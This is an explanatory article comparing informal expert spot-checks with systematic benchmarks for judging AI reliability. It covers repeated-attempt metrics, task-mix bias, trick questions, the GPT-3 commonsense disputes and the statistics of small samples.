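# Expert spot-checks and systematic benchmarks as ways of judging AI reliability

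## What spot-checks, benchmarks and reliability are

Professionals usually judge how far they can trust an AI system by trying it on a few questions from their own work or by looking up its score on a standard test. The first method is a spot-check, an informal trial in which one person chooses the questions and grades the answers. The second uses a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a set scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every system. The two methods often lead to different conclusions about the same system.

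Feldman and Karbasi (2025), in *Gödel Test*, describe a trial that is close to a spot-check, though two people ran it and documented it more carefully than most users would. Both are computer scientists who work on submodular maximization, the mathematics of choosing the best set of items when each extra item adds less than the one before. They wrote five conjectures in their field that they thought a strong student could settle within a day. They gave each one to GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, with one or two relevant papers and no hints. The model produced nearly correct proofs for three conjectures, and for one of these it found a different bound that refuted what the researchers had expected. It failed on the other two, with proofs that looked convincing until the researchers checked them in detail. They concluded that GPT-5 did well when a single, straightforward line of reasoning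 was enough and badly when it had to combine techniques, but they warned that five conjectures were too few to settle much.

Different benchmarks gave GPT-5 quite different scores. *Introducing GPT-5*, OpenAI's August 2025 announcement, reports 94.6% on that year's AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. The research group Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 86% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but at 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and at 22% on the top tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics. Someone could therefore rate GPT-5's mathematical ability at 95%, 22% or "three out of five" and cite a respectable source for each figure.

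### Verdict, capability and reliability

A verdict is the lasting belief about a system's reliability that a person or organisation takes from a trial and acts on. Verdicts tend to be shorter than the evidence behind them. A month after Feldman and Karbasi's paper appeared, *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) reported in one sentence that they gave five open questions to GPT-5-pro and that it "could solve three of them". This summary replaced the original "nearly correct" with "solve", and GPT-5 with GPT-5-pro, a separate version that reasons for longer.

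"Could solve three" also blurs capability and reliability. Capability is whether a system can do a task at all under good conditions, while reliability is how often it does the task correctly in repeated, ordinary use. One correct proof establishes capability on that conjecture, even if the model would have failed the next nine attempts. A single failure establishes much less, because a later attempt might have worked. Neither outcome is enough to estimate how often the model would succeed.

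Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a wider notion of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and apply it to AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, meaning the same behaviour on repeated runs;
- robustness, meaning that performance holds up when a tool fails or a user rewords the request;
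- predictability, meaning that the system's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety, meaning that failures do limited damage.

In a study of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study's measure of consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. It equals 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. Consistency alone is therefore no reason to trust a system, and a professional deciding whether to hand over work also needs the success rate.

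### Repeated attempts at the same task

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. It writes its answer a fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different word early in a long proof can change the rest of the proof. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, keeps the request and the database identical from run to run, and this random drawing alone makes the conversations differ. Rabanser and colleagues mention rounding in the computer's arithmetic as another source of variation.

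Researchers use three measures of success over repeated attempts. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces it to 2021 work on code generation. Pass@k suits programming because a programmer can run automatic tests on many candidate programs and keep one that works. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts are correct, for jobs such as customer service, where every customer needs the right outcome the first time.

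Suppose a model gets a task right 90% of the time and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that four attempts all fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%, so pass@4 is 99.99%. The chance that all four succeed is 0.9⁴, so pass^4 is 65.6%. Pass@4 is useful only to someone who can tell which of the four answers is right, and Feldman and Karbasi's convincing but wrong proofs suggest that this can take a lot of work.

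*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, runs each task three times and uses pass@3 as a sign of capability, pass@1 as what a user should expect from one run, and pass^3 as a sign of reliability. Its pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as its pass^3 scores.

Testers rarely know the true success rate, so they estimate these quantities from a limited number of runs. If a system succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, *τ-bench* estimates pass^k as the number of ways to pick k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to pick k attempts from all n. With nine successes in ten attempts and k = 4, that is 126 divided by 210, or 60%. Raising the observed 90% to the fourth power would give 65.6%. This shortcut overestimates pass^k on average when the success rate is estimated from a few runs.

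*ReliabilityBench* (2026) notes that pass^k equals pass@1 to the power k only when attempts are independent, and that in real runs they often aren't. For instance, a tool that is down for an hour spoils every attempt in that hour.

A more common mistake is to apply the formula to an average over many different tasks. Two systems can get the same 80% benchmark score in different ways. System A always solves eight tasks in ten and never solves the other two, while System B has an 80% chance on every task. For A, pass@4 and pass^4 are both 80%, but for B, pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is only 41%. A user can learn which tasks not to give A, but B might get any task wrong.

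Real systems resemble both. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran current models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once, but its pass^20 was 17.60%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on pass@1 (58.31%) but second on pass^20 (46.89%). If all the tasks had been equally hard for Astra and the attempts independent, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%. Its successes must therefore be concentrated in tasks it gets right nearly every time, which makes it more like system A.

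### The five steps of a judgement

Spot-checks and benchmarks differ at every step of judging a system's reliability: choosing questions and a setup, running one or more trials, grading the answers, predicting performance on untried tasks, and later keeping or revising the verdict.

| Step | Spot-check | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions and setup | One person picks questions from their own work and uses the prompts and tools at hand | Designers fix the tasks, prompts and tools in advance |
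| Running trials | A handful of questions, often with one attempt each | Dozens to thousands of tasks, sometimes with repeated attempts |
| Grading | The same person reads the answers and decides | An answer key, a program or a group of graders applies one rule to every system |
| Predicting untried tasks | The person extrapolates from the few answers they saw | Readers assume that the average carries over to their own work |
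| Keeping or revising the verdict | The person tries again when an occasion arises, or never | Testers run the same tasks on each new model |

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a trial of AI on ordinary office work. In February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried AI agents on three tasks from Epoch's work: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Ho chose tasks that mattered to the job and that should be relatively hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each. He wrote that more effort would have improved the results, but he wanted the trial to reflect how he really used AI. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for this part of the setup, meaning the prompts, tools and settings used to get a system's best performance.

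Benchmark designers make choices of this kind as well. In *Humanity's First Exam*, for example, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built their test from easy questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly. But a benchmark's choices are open to inspection and stay the same for every system, while a person running a spot-check can change them from one model to the next. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) define "vibe-testing" by the way users adapt both what they ask and how they judge the reply. Of their 51 mostly technical survey respondents, 82% had tried it.

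Ho graded three tasks by whether he would use the results in practice, and all three failed. The website worked, but many of its economic predictions were far from those of the original. After two rounds of feedback, some forty comments in all, the article still had so many small errors that he preferred to start again. The publishing agent moved the main text across but made up the footnotes. A benchmark needs a grading rule that somebody else can apply. *ReliabilityBench* uses a program that compares the state of the system before and after the agent's work and returns either 1 or 0. This makes it practical to run many trials, but it leaves out whatever the program cannot check. By contrast, checking proofs took Feldman and Karbasi so long that they stopped at five conjectures and a single model.

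A trial becomes a judgment of reliability when someone uses it to predict how a system will do on other tasks. Feldman and Karbasi inferred from two failures that combining proof techniques was a major limitation of GPT-5. Ho was more cautious, noting that three tasks did not represent his whole job. He also compared his result with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations, on which GPT-5.2 had already matched human experts. A manager who saw only the GDPval result would probably have planned differently for the same office than one who saw only Ho's three failures.

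Verdicts on AI can also become outdated. Epoch AI ranked GPT-5 first of 136 models at its release but has since ranked it 71st of 242, so Feldman and Karbasi's findings, whether or not they were accurate in September 2025, are a poor guide to what AI can now do in mathematics. Some experts do test newer models. The mathematician Timothy Gowers was already following the models' progress when, in May 2026, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced what he judged to be PhD-level research in about an hour. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) calls the resulting change in his opinion "a fairly large revision".

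### What "too high" and "too low" mean

To say that a verdict overrates or underrates AI, one needs something to compare it with. The relevant figure is the success rate on the tasks the person would actually hand over, with the model, prompts and tools they would actually use. It depends on the task mix, that is, the proportions of different kinds of task. If a share w₁ of the work is of a kind the system gets right with probability p₁, a share w₂ of a kind it gets right with probability p₂, and so on, the success rate is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

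Suppose 80% of the tasks an accountant would give an AI system are routine summaries and 20% are tax puzzles, and the system gets 95% of the summaries and 40% of the puzzles right. Its overall success rate on this work is 84%. If the accountant tests only puzzles because they seem more demanding, the estimate will be near 40%, which is far too low. Testing only summaries gives 95%, which is too high. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would report 67.5%, which is also too low for this accountant, even though every answer is scored correctly. If the accountant then decides to keep the puzzles back, the success rate on the remaining work is 95%, so an estimate of 84% is now too low.

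A high benchmark score therefore does not prove that a disappointed expert is wrong. In *Why Claude Fable 5 struggles with expert level research*, Loch (2026), a historian with a long-standing interest in Egyptology, describes asking Anthropic's model about ancient Egyptian temples for his own project. He was "not impressed". He found errors hidden in confident answers, along with two useful books he had not known about. Two months earlier, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked the same model first on its Intelligence Index, with a score of 64.9. It had also placed the model seven points above the previous leader on its test of knowledge and hallucination, the tendency to make things up. Both results can be correct, because a model can lead every rival and still get too much wrong about Egyptian temples. Loch's verdict would be too harsh only if the model did better on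 his future questions than he now expects.

"Not impressed" is hard to check unless the person turns it into a forecast, such as how many of the next twenty requests the system will get right. That forecast is separate from the decision whether to use the system. Someone who expects 95% correct answers may reasonably refuse to use a tool if the other 5% could delete a database, without underrating the AI. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason, since an average can hide a rare disaster.

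## How the choice of questions and setup shapes a spot-check

The person running a spot-check chooses what to ask, which system to ask, and how to word the request. These choices can shift the result by tens of percentage points, in the system's favour or against it.

### What people ask and what they look for

Itzhak and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media for their April 2026 survey of vibe-testing. About half were AI specialists, so the findings may not hold for doctors or lawyers. Of the respondents, 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Respondents mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared two models' answers side by side. When judging those answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at how well the answer fitted into their work.

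The researchers also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They chose them for variety, so the collection shows what reviewers do but not how often they do it. Reviewers varied the kind of task, its complexity, its real-world setting, the role or audience they specified, how much they left unstated, how tightly they constrained the answer, and whether they supplied reference material. Their criteria varied even more, and included tone, how tiring an answer was to read, whether the model resisted instructions, and whether it felt human. Two people can therefore run the same prompt, agree that both answers are correct, and prefer different models.

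Itzhak and colleagues tested whether such differences change the winner. They took 100 short programming problems from each of two benchmarks and invented four users, from a beginner student to an advanced developer. A language model rewrote the problems to suit each user, and pairs of models answered both the original and the rewritten versions. If only one model solved a problem, that model won. Otherwise, language models standing in for the user picked the answer that user would prefer. The table gives the share of problems from one of the benchmarks on which GPT-5.1 beat GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model.

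| Imagined user | Original wording | Neutral rewording | Personalised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner student | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

Personalised prompts reversed the result for the two learners. The researchers read some of the answers and found that GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor even when not asked to. A beginner who pasted in only the problem would have seen GPT-OSS-20B, the weaker model, at its most helpful. But the effect depends on the pair of models, and rewording the prompts made much less difference when two Qwen models of different sizes were compared.

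No real beginners took part in the experiment. Six graduate students checked 32 of the comparisons and agreed with the language-model judges 89% of the time on the original wording. On the eight personalised comparisons, agreement was low and the check was inconclusive. Two of the three judges were GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B themselves. The experiment is good evidence that a prompt's wording can reverse a language model's preference. The claim that it would also reverse a person's preference is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

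### Hard questions and easy ones

Even with fixed criteria and a fixed prompt style, a tester can misjudge a system's reliability if the test has a different mix of tasks from real use. Suppose a system gets 95% of routine tasks and 50% of hard tasks right, and 90% of the tasks in real use are routine. Its success rate in use is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, or 90.5%. An expert who wants to find its limits might make 70% of the test questions hard. The expected score is then 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 50%, or 63.5%, which is 27 percentage points below the success rate in use even if the expert grades every answer correctly.

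That gap is the product of two differences. The share of hard tasks is 60 percentage points higher in the trial than in real use, and the system scores 45 points lower on hard tasks than on routine ones, so the gap is 0.6 × 45 = 27 points. Asking more questions in the same proportions doesn't reduce the gap and only makes the estimate of 63.5% more precise.

Experts understandably lean towards hard questions. Someone who can do the routine work in minutes is more curious about the rest, and easy questions can feel like a waste of a trial. The programmer Sean Goedecke adds in *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good* that many people keep a set of favourite test questions, typically ones that other models got wrong, which makes the set harder than ordinary work.

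A trial made up only of routine questions has the opposite fault. The tester in the example would see a 95% success rate. Although that is only 4.5 points too high, it implies a failure rate of 5%, when the rate in real use would be 9.5%. The trial also leaves out the hard tasks, which cause more than half of the failures in real use.

Demonstrations can make a system look even better, because the presenter chooses which answers to show as well as which questions to ask. In *GPT-3*, Gwern Branwen describes writing poetry with OpenAI's model of that name in 2020, and estimates that one poem in three to five was worth showing once the prompt was right. A page containing only those poems makes it look as if the system always writes well. Some presenters disclose their selection. In *The Generative Age*, a note introducing an invented GPT-3 interview with Marcus Aurelius says that it contains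 the best responses.

Familiar textbook questions make a system look more reliable than it is, because it has probably seen them, or similar ones, in the text it learned from. Scott Alexander's *My Bet* (2022) retells an example that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found in GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. Given a sentence to complete about growing up in Athens and speaking fluent something, GPT-2 answered "Greek", but when the sentence was about the island of Mykonos, it answered "Creole". A tester who asked only about Athens would have credited the model with knowing where people speak Greek, when it may only have reproduced what people write about Athens.

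### Trick questions

Many spot-checks consist of a single trick question. A popular one in early 2026 came from a Mastodon user called Kevin, who wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that he tried four chatbots and all four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The software company Opper then asked 53 models the question once each, and only 11 got it right, according to its *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. GPT-5.2 was among the models that answered wrongly, despite doing well on GDPval.

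IBM reports that sceptics on social media took the failures as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while defenders blamed the question for being unclear. Unclear wording doesn't explain the failures well. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) tried six phrasings on seven models, and six of the models preferred walking every time, while the seventh preferred driving every time. Hiding or neutralising the distance moved all seven towards driving. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash* (2026) identifies a similar cause, which it calls salience bias. The number in the question draws the model towards an answer about short distances and away from the unstated requirement that the car has to be there.

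The weakness is therefore real, but sceptics can't tell from the car wash question how often ordinary work contains a prominent but misleading detail. A tax adviser might come across such a detail once a day or once a year, and the AI's success rate on tax work depends on how often that happens.

Goedecke argues that trick questions are also becoming less informative. Strong models can now solve simple puzzles about a ball in a box, so testers have to devise harder tricks, and many strong models fail some particular trick anyway. Picture prompts have a similar problem. The programmer Simon Willison is known for asking each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawings were once enough to tell good models from bad ones at a glance. But if one model now puts the pelican's feet on the pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it is hard to say which model is better.

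### Prompts, versions and tools

The way a model is prompted can change the result even when the question stays the same. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question 20 times under each of three conditions. It was correct every time when given only a short set of instructions on how to reason, and again in 100 further runs. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts like those used in commercial products, it was correct 6 times out of 20 with one and never with the other. Someone who tests the bare model and someone who tests the product could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

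Testers who use an old or free version of a model also see weaker performance than they would from a better one. In February 2025, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* responded to errors Marcus had reported in tables made by ChatGPT. It found that GPT-4o did leave out several US states, but OpenAI's o1, a model built to reason at more length, listed all fifty. Two years earlier, a commenter on *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* had complained about people who reported on GPT-4 after trying GPT-3.5.

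Missing tools can also lower a system's performance in a spot-check. A model without web access cannot look up last week's court ruling, and one that cannot run code has to add up a long column of figures by predicting digits. A trial without these tools underrates the system if the tester's office would provide them, but is about right if the office blocks them for security reasons.

### Gwern's argument about failures

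The most prominent disputes over how to elicit answers from a model concerned GPT-3. The 2020 model continued whatever text a user typed and had not been trained as an assistant, so a user who wanted an answer had to write something that an answer would naturally follow. After many experiments with prompts, Gwern concluded that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence".

The argument relies on success being stronger evidence than failure. A model can hardly write a good parody of an author without having learned something about that author's style, but it can fail for many reasons unrelated to what it has learned. The prompt may look like the start of a joke, the random choice of words may go wrong early on, or the software may split words into chunks that hide individual letters from the model. Gwern compares this to an IQ test, which a child can easily fail on purpose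 but can hardly ace by accident. On this view, the important question is whether any prompt works.

GPT-3's results could depend heavily on how the prompt was written. It did much better at arithmetic when users put commas in long numbers. On Word in Context, a benchmark that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, OpenAI's paper reported a score below chance, and better prompts later raised it above 70%. GPT-3 also translated French into English worse when given ten worked examples than when the prompt simply labelled each language, apparently because it continued the examples as if they were a story.

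The argument has two limits. A success proves little when the answer is easy to guess, as with a choice between walking and driving. And since nobody can try every prompt, a critic could never conclude under the "any prompt" standard that a model lacks an ability. Gwern's stopping point is to rule out the common causes of false failures before considering that the model can't do the task. Even then, the argument concerns only capability. A model that succeeds with one prompt in fifty has the knowledge, but it is of little use to someone who will write only one prompt.

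### Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3

In August 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in the MIT Technology Review article *GPT-3, Bloviator* that GPT-3 had a poor grasp of the world. In one of their examples, a thirsty person with a cold pours a spoonful of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and the model continued the story with "You are now dead."

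Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, published all 157 tests behind the article. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these figures "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be difficult and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every question that the game answered sensibly and kept no record of how many there were. A colleague then ran the remaining questions on GPT-3, because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access. The results therefore cover only questions that a related system had already failed, and they can't be used to estimate GPT-3's success rate on commonsense questions in general.

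Gwern objected to using AI Dungeon as a stand-in for GPT-3. The game's developers had retrained the model on adventure stories and changed how it chose words, and GPT-3 itself solved half of the questions that the game had failed. The selection of questions therefore made GPT-3 look worse than it was on questions of this kind, although the grape juice answer was still bad.

In June 2022, Alexander ran six of the published failures through a newer GPT-3 and scored it at 4.5 out of 6. He also returned to a question from Marcus's earlier tests of GPT-2, about keys left in a pub. When the question was written as a story to continue, the answer was that the keys were now in a purse. When it was asked directly, the answer was that they were still on the table, although Alexander's direct version was also simpler.

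Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, replied by rerunning 80 examples, almost the whole set. By their strict grading, successes had risen only from 45% to 50%. They pointed out that someone who retests only the failures can find improvement but not decline. For example, GPT-3 had once correctly answered that a log with six frogs holds seven after two leave and three join, but the newer version answered five. Chance alone can also make a model seem improved, because if it gets a question right half the time, rerunning its failures on the same model will turn about half of them into successes.

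In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported correct answers to all 15 problems from Alexander's post. Commenters suspected that GPT-4 had seen the published questions in training. One of them reworded a couple of the questions and found that it did just as well, which is reassuring, but the check was very small.

Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many new failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he agreed that they could. Both sides thus accepted that a determined tester could break the next model. If they were right, another failure found this way would be little evidence of how often the model would fail someone who was not trying to break it.

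### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

A similar argument followed in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in *The Economist* how GPT-3 had given serious answers to absurd questions, such as one about transporting Egypt across a bridge. He concluded that it didn't understand the concepts. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reported that GPT-3 could often tell nonsense from real questions when given one added instruction, to answer nonsense with "yo be real" and real questions normally.

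In reply, one critic, Davis, ran his own trials and published all of them. He found that GPT-3 sometimes answered "yo be real" to meaningful questions, and that when he also gave it the option of "I don't know", it used that for many easy ones. The instruction had made GPT-3 more likely to reject questions in general, and only somewhat better at telling meaningful questions from meaningless ones.

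The other reply, from a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, was that the hint made the test far easier. Perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense in ordinary text, but a reader who has just been told that some questions will be nonsense might expect one in three. Being 80% sure that a question is nonsense means odds of 4 to 1. To reach those odds, the evidence in the question has to multiply the odds by 8 if the reader starts from one in three, and by about 40,000 if the reader starts from one in 10,000. A crude clue, such as two words that rarely appear together, might be enough in the first case but not in the second.

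When ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, commenters reported that it handled Hofstadter's examples without any hint. His questions had revealed a real fault in GPT-3 as people normally used it, and the fault lasted about half a year.

### Whether the tester should help

The GPT-3 disputes leave open how reliable the system is for ordinary users, who also prompt badly. A trial with carefully tuned prompts would overstate the system's success rate for an accountant who types one hurried sentence. The commenter's point about hints also applies, because in real work nobody tells the system that the next question contains a mistake.

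A trial meant to predict next week's results should use the prompts, version and tools that people will use next week, as Anson Ho's trial at Epoch AI did. But an unaided trial cannot show that AI is unable to do the job. Suppose a system succeeds on 60% of an office's tasks with hurried prompts and on 85% with good ones. The manager needs the 60% figure to plan the coming month and the 85% figure to decide whether to pay for staff training.

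A more elaborate setup does not always raise the score. The car wash results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that a manager who tests a model with a short prompt and then buys a product built on it may find that the product performs worse than the model did in the test.

### Drawing questions from past work

The simplest way to guard against a skewed task mix is to choose the questions at random. A tester can number recent pieces of work, such as the last 200 client requests, and draw 20 with a random number generator. The tester should do this before seeing any of the system's output. Otherwise, after an easy success, they may be tempted to replace a dull question or look for a harder one.

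If 10% of the work is hard, a random draw of 20 tasks will contain no hard ones about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The tester can instead draw ten routine and ten hard tasks and weight the two results by their real shares of the work. In the earlier example, success rates of 95% on routine tasks and 50% on hard ones would give a plain average of 72.5%, but weights of 0.9 and 0.1 bring the estimate back to 90.5%.

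Past work is still an imperfect guide, because it leaves out jobs that people would only attempt with AI, and anything already published may be in the model's training data. Checking the model's answers also takes time. Goedecke gives a coding model the same task he is working on himself so that he can judge its solution properly, but he admits that a poor model can waste a lot of his effort. He needed about three months to decide that GPT-5 was strong at programming.

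A written record makes the result usable later. It should include the date, the exact model and version, the full prompt, any files and tools, the settings, and the number of attempts. Users don't always know which model they are testing. According to Gwern, AI Dungeon always used the older GPT-2 for the first reply to a custom prompt, so anyone who stopped there had not tested GPT-3. In *Reports on Informal Experiments*, Davis keeps a public list of his trials, most of them labelled with the model and the month. He and Marcus also published every prompt they ran on GPT-3 in 2020, so other people could try the same questions on its successors.

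## What a small number of trials can show

Drawing questions at random from past work corrects a skewed task mix, but the result still depends partly on luck. Ten correct answers in a row may come from a system that never fails, or from one that fails quite often but happened not to. A tester can calculate how often a system could fail and still plausibly produce such a run.

### What a clean run proves

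Suppose a system fails on a share q of someone's tasks, and a tester draws n of those tasks at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)ⁿ. If the system fails half the time, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so that result makes a 50% failure rate hard to believe. If it fails 30% of the time, the chance is about 17%, which is too high to rule that rate out.

Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

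q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system succeeds in all of five trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 45%. With no failures, the bound falls to 26% after ten trials, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. For a large number of trials n, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a system's true failure rate were above 26%, fewer than one in twenty ten-task trials would have no failures. Ten successes in ten tasks therefore put the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at 26%, though the true rate may be far lower. This does not mean the rate has a 95% chance of being under 26%, because that probability also depends on what the tester already had reason to believe.

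For example, suppose a tester thinks a system is equally likely to fail 1% of the time or 20% of the time. The chance of ten clean results is 90% in the first case and 11% in the second, so getting them moves the odds to about 8 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two possible rates are 1% and 5%, the chances are 90% and 60%, and the odds move only to 3 to 2. Ten trials can identify many poor systems, but they barely distinguish a good system from a very good one.

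When every trial fails, the same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate. All three of Anson Ho's trials at Epoch AI failed, so the 95% upper bound for tasks like his is 63%. These failures are good evidence against handing over such tasks unchecked, but they don't rule out a success rate above 50%.

### How rare faults stay hidden

The table applies this arithmetic to five failure rates, assuming that the tester draws tasks at random and recognises every failure.

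| True failure rate | Chance that ten trials show no failure | Trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

Few people will run 299 trials, because at half an hour per task, the least that Ho spent, they would take about 150 hours. Yet a 1% fault can matter to an office that sends a thousand AI-written letters a year, since about ten will be wrong. The same numbers apply to a supervisor who checks a sample of an AI system's output.

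Short trials can also lead testers to different conclusions about the same system. If 100 people each run ten trials on a system that fails 5% of the time, about 60 will see no failures, 31 will see one and 9 will see two or more. Their results will average 5%, but no single tester can get that figure, because ten trials can only give a failure rate of 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Most of these testers will rate the system slightly too high. The rest will think it at least twice as bad as it is, and any who stop using it after an early failure will not see the later results that could correct their estimate.

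### Why people trust short trials

In *Belief in the Law of Small Numbers*, Tversky and Kahneman (1971) tested psychologists' trust in small samples. They asked people at two professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 subjects had given a statistically significant result, and to estimate the chance that a further ten subjects would give a significant result on their own. The median answer was 85%, while a reasonable answer was about 48%. Even if the real effect is as large as the first result suggests, the expected result from a group half the size is close to the threshold for significance, so the group is about as likely to miss it as to reach it. Of 84 respondents, nine gave an answer between 40% and 60%.

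Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people expect a small sample to resemble its population much more closely than it usually does. Their respondents made this mistake despite training in statistics, so expertise in law or medicine is unlikely to prevent it in someone testing an AI system. This is an inference, though, because the respondents were asked about repeating a psychology experiment. Experience with ordinary software may make the problem worse. If a spreadsheet adds up one column correctly, it will probably add up the next, so one or two trials are informative for most programs. People who judge a language model the same way will trust it too soon.

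A second line of research concerns rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues had students choose between pairs of gambles. Half of the students read the probabilities. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each one as often as they liked, drawing one outcome per click, before making a single choice that counted. One pair offered a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the risky option, compared with 72% of those who learned from clicking.

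Much of this difference comes from short samples. The students typically made about 15 draws, or seven or eight per button. With seven draws, the chance of never seeing a loss that occurs 10% of the time is 0.9⁷, or 48%. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws influenced choices more than earlier ones, which makes the useful sample even smaller. Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalysed the data and argued that the draws people saw explained nearly all of the result, so there was little need to assume a special tendency to neglect rare events.

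A spot-check resembles the button task in that nobody tells the tester the failure rate, trying the system again is optional, and most people stop early. Wrong AI answers can look right, which makes the effect stronger than in the experiment, where a loss appeared on the screen as a number. But AI users also hear about other people's failures, which weakens the effect because a rare failure that thousands of people share online can seem common. A tester who relies on a clean run of their own will tend to underrate rare faults, while one who has mostly read about the car wash question may overrate them. The gambling experiments can't show which influence is stronger among professionals.

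### First Proof

A test with few questions is still a small sample, even when experts set and grade the questions carefully. In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI systems on research problems that they have solved but not yet published. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe the June 2026 round in *First Proof Second Batch*. It was the first in which they ran and graded the tests themselves. They gave four systems ten problems from different fields, with 24 hours for the whole set and no human help. Thirty specialists refereed the answers without knowing which system had written them.

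The best system was ProofCouncil, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University around ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, with other models available for advice. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* that ProofCouncil solved six or seven of the ten problems, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone solved four or five. The scores are ranges because it was unclear whether the flaws in some proofs were easy to repair.

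That border changes a score by ten percentage points, but chance matters far more. For seven successes out of ten, the 95% interval is 35% to 93%. A system would solve seven or more problems only 2.5% of the time if its true success rate were 35%, and seven or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 93%. Six out of ten gives an interval of 26% to 88%. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five out of ten gives 19% to 81%, which overlaps heavily with ProofCouncil's range.

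It can also be debatable which trials to count. A technical fault left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem, and excluding that problem changes its result from seven of ten to seven of nine, with an interval of 40% to 97%. The missing answer should count as a failure when judging how the system performs in practice, since technical faults happen there too, but there is a case for excluding it when judging mathematical ability.

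First Proof would need about 80 problems to bring the margin of error down to about ten points either way. With three referees for each problem, as in June, that would require about 240 specialists. Feldman and Karbasi's smaller trial had an even wider interval, 15% to 95% if the three nearly correct proofs out of five count as successes.

These intervals also assume that the ten problems are a random sample of some larger set, and the set here is narrow. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5 without the Pro setting, and none solved any of the ten. The organisers dropped one candidate problem because a model immediately reduced it to a published result. The scores therefore apply to problems that other models had already failed to solve, and they probably understate how ProofCouncil would do on unscreened research problems.

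Ten problems are still enough to show that a system can do something. One system solved a problem about random processes using a different method from the contributors', and its proof impressed the referees.

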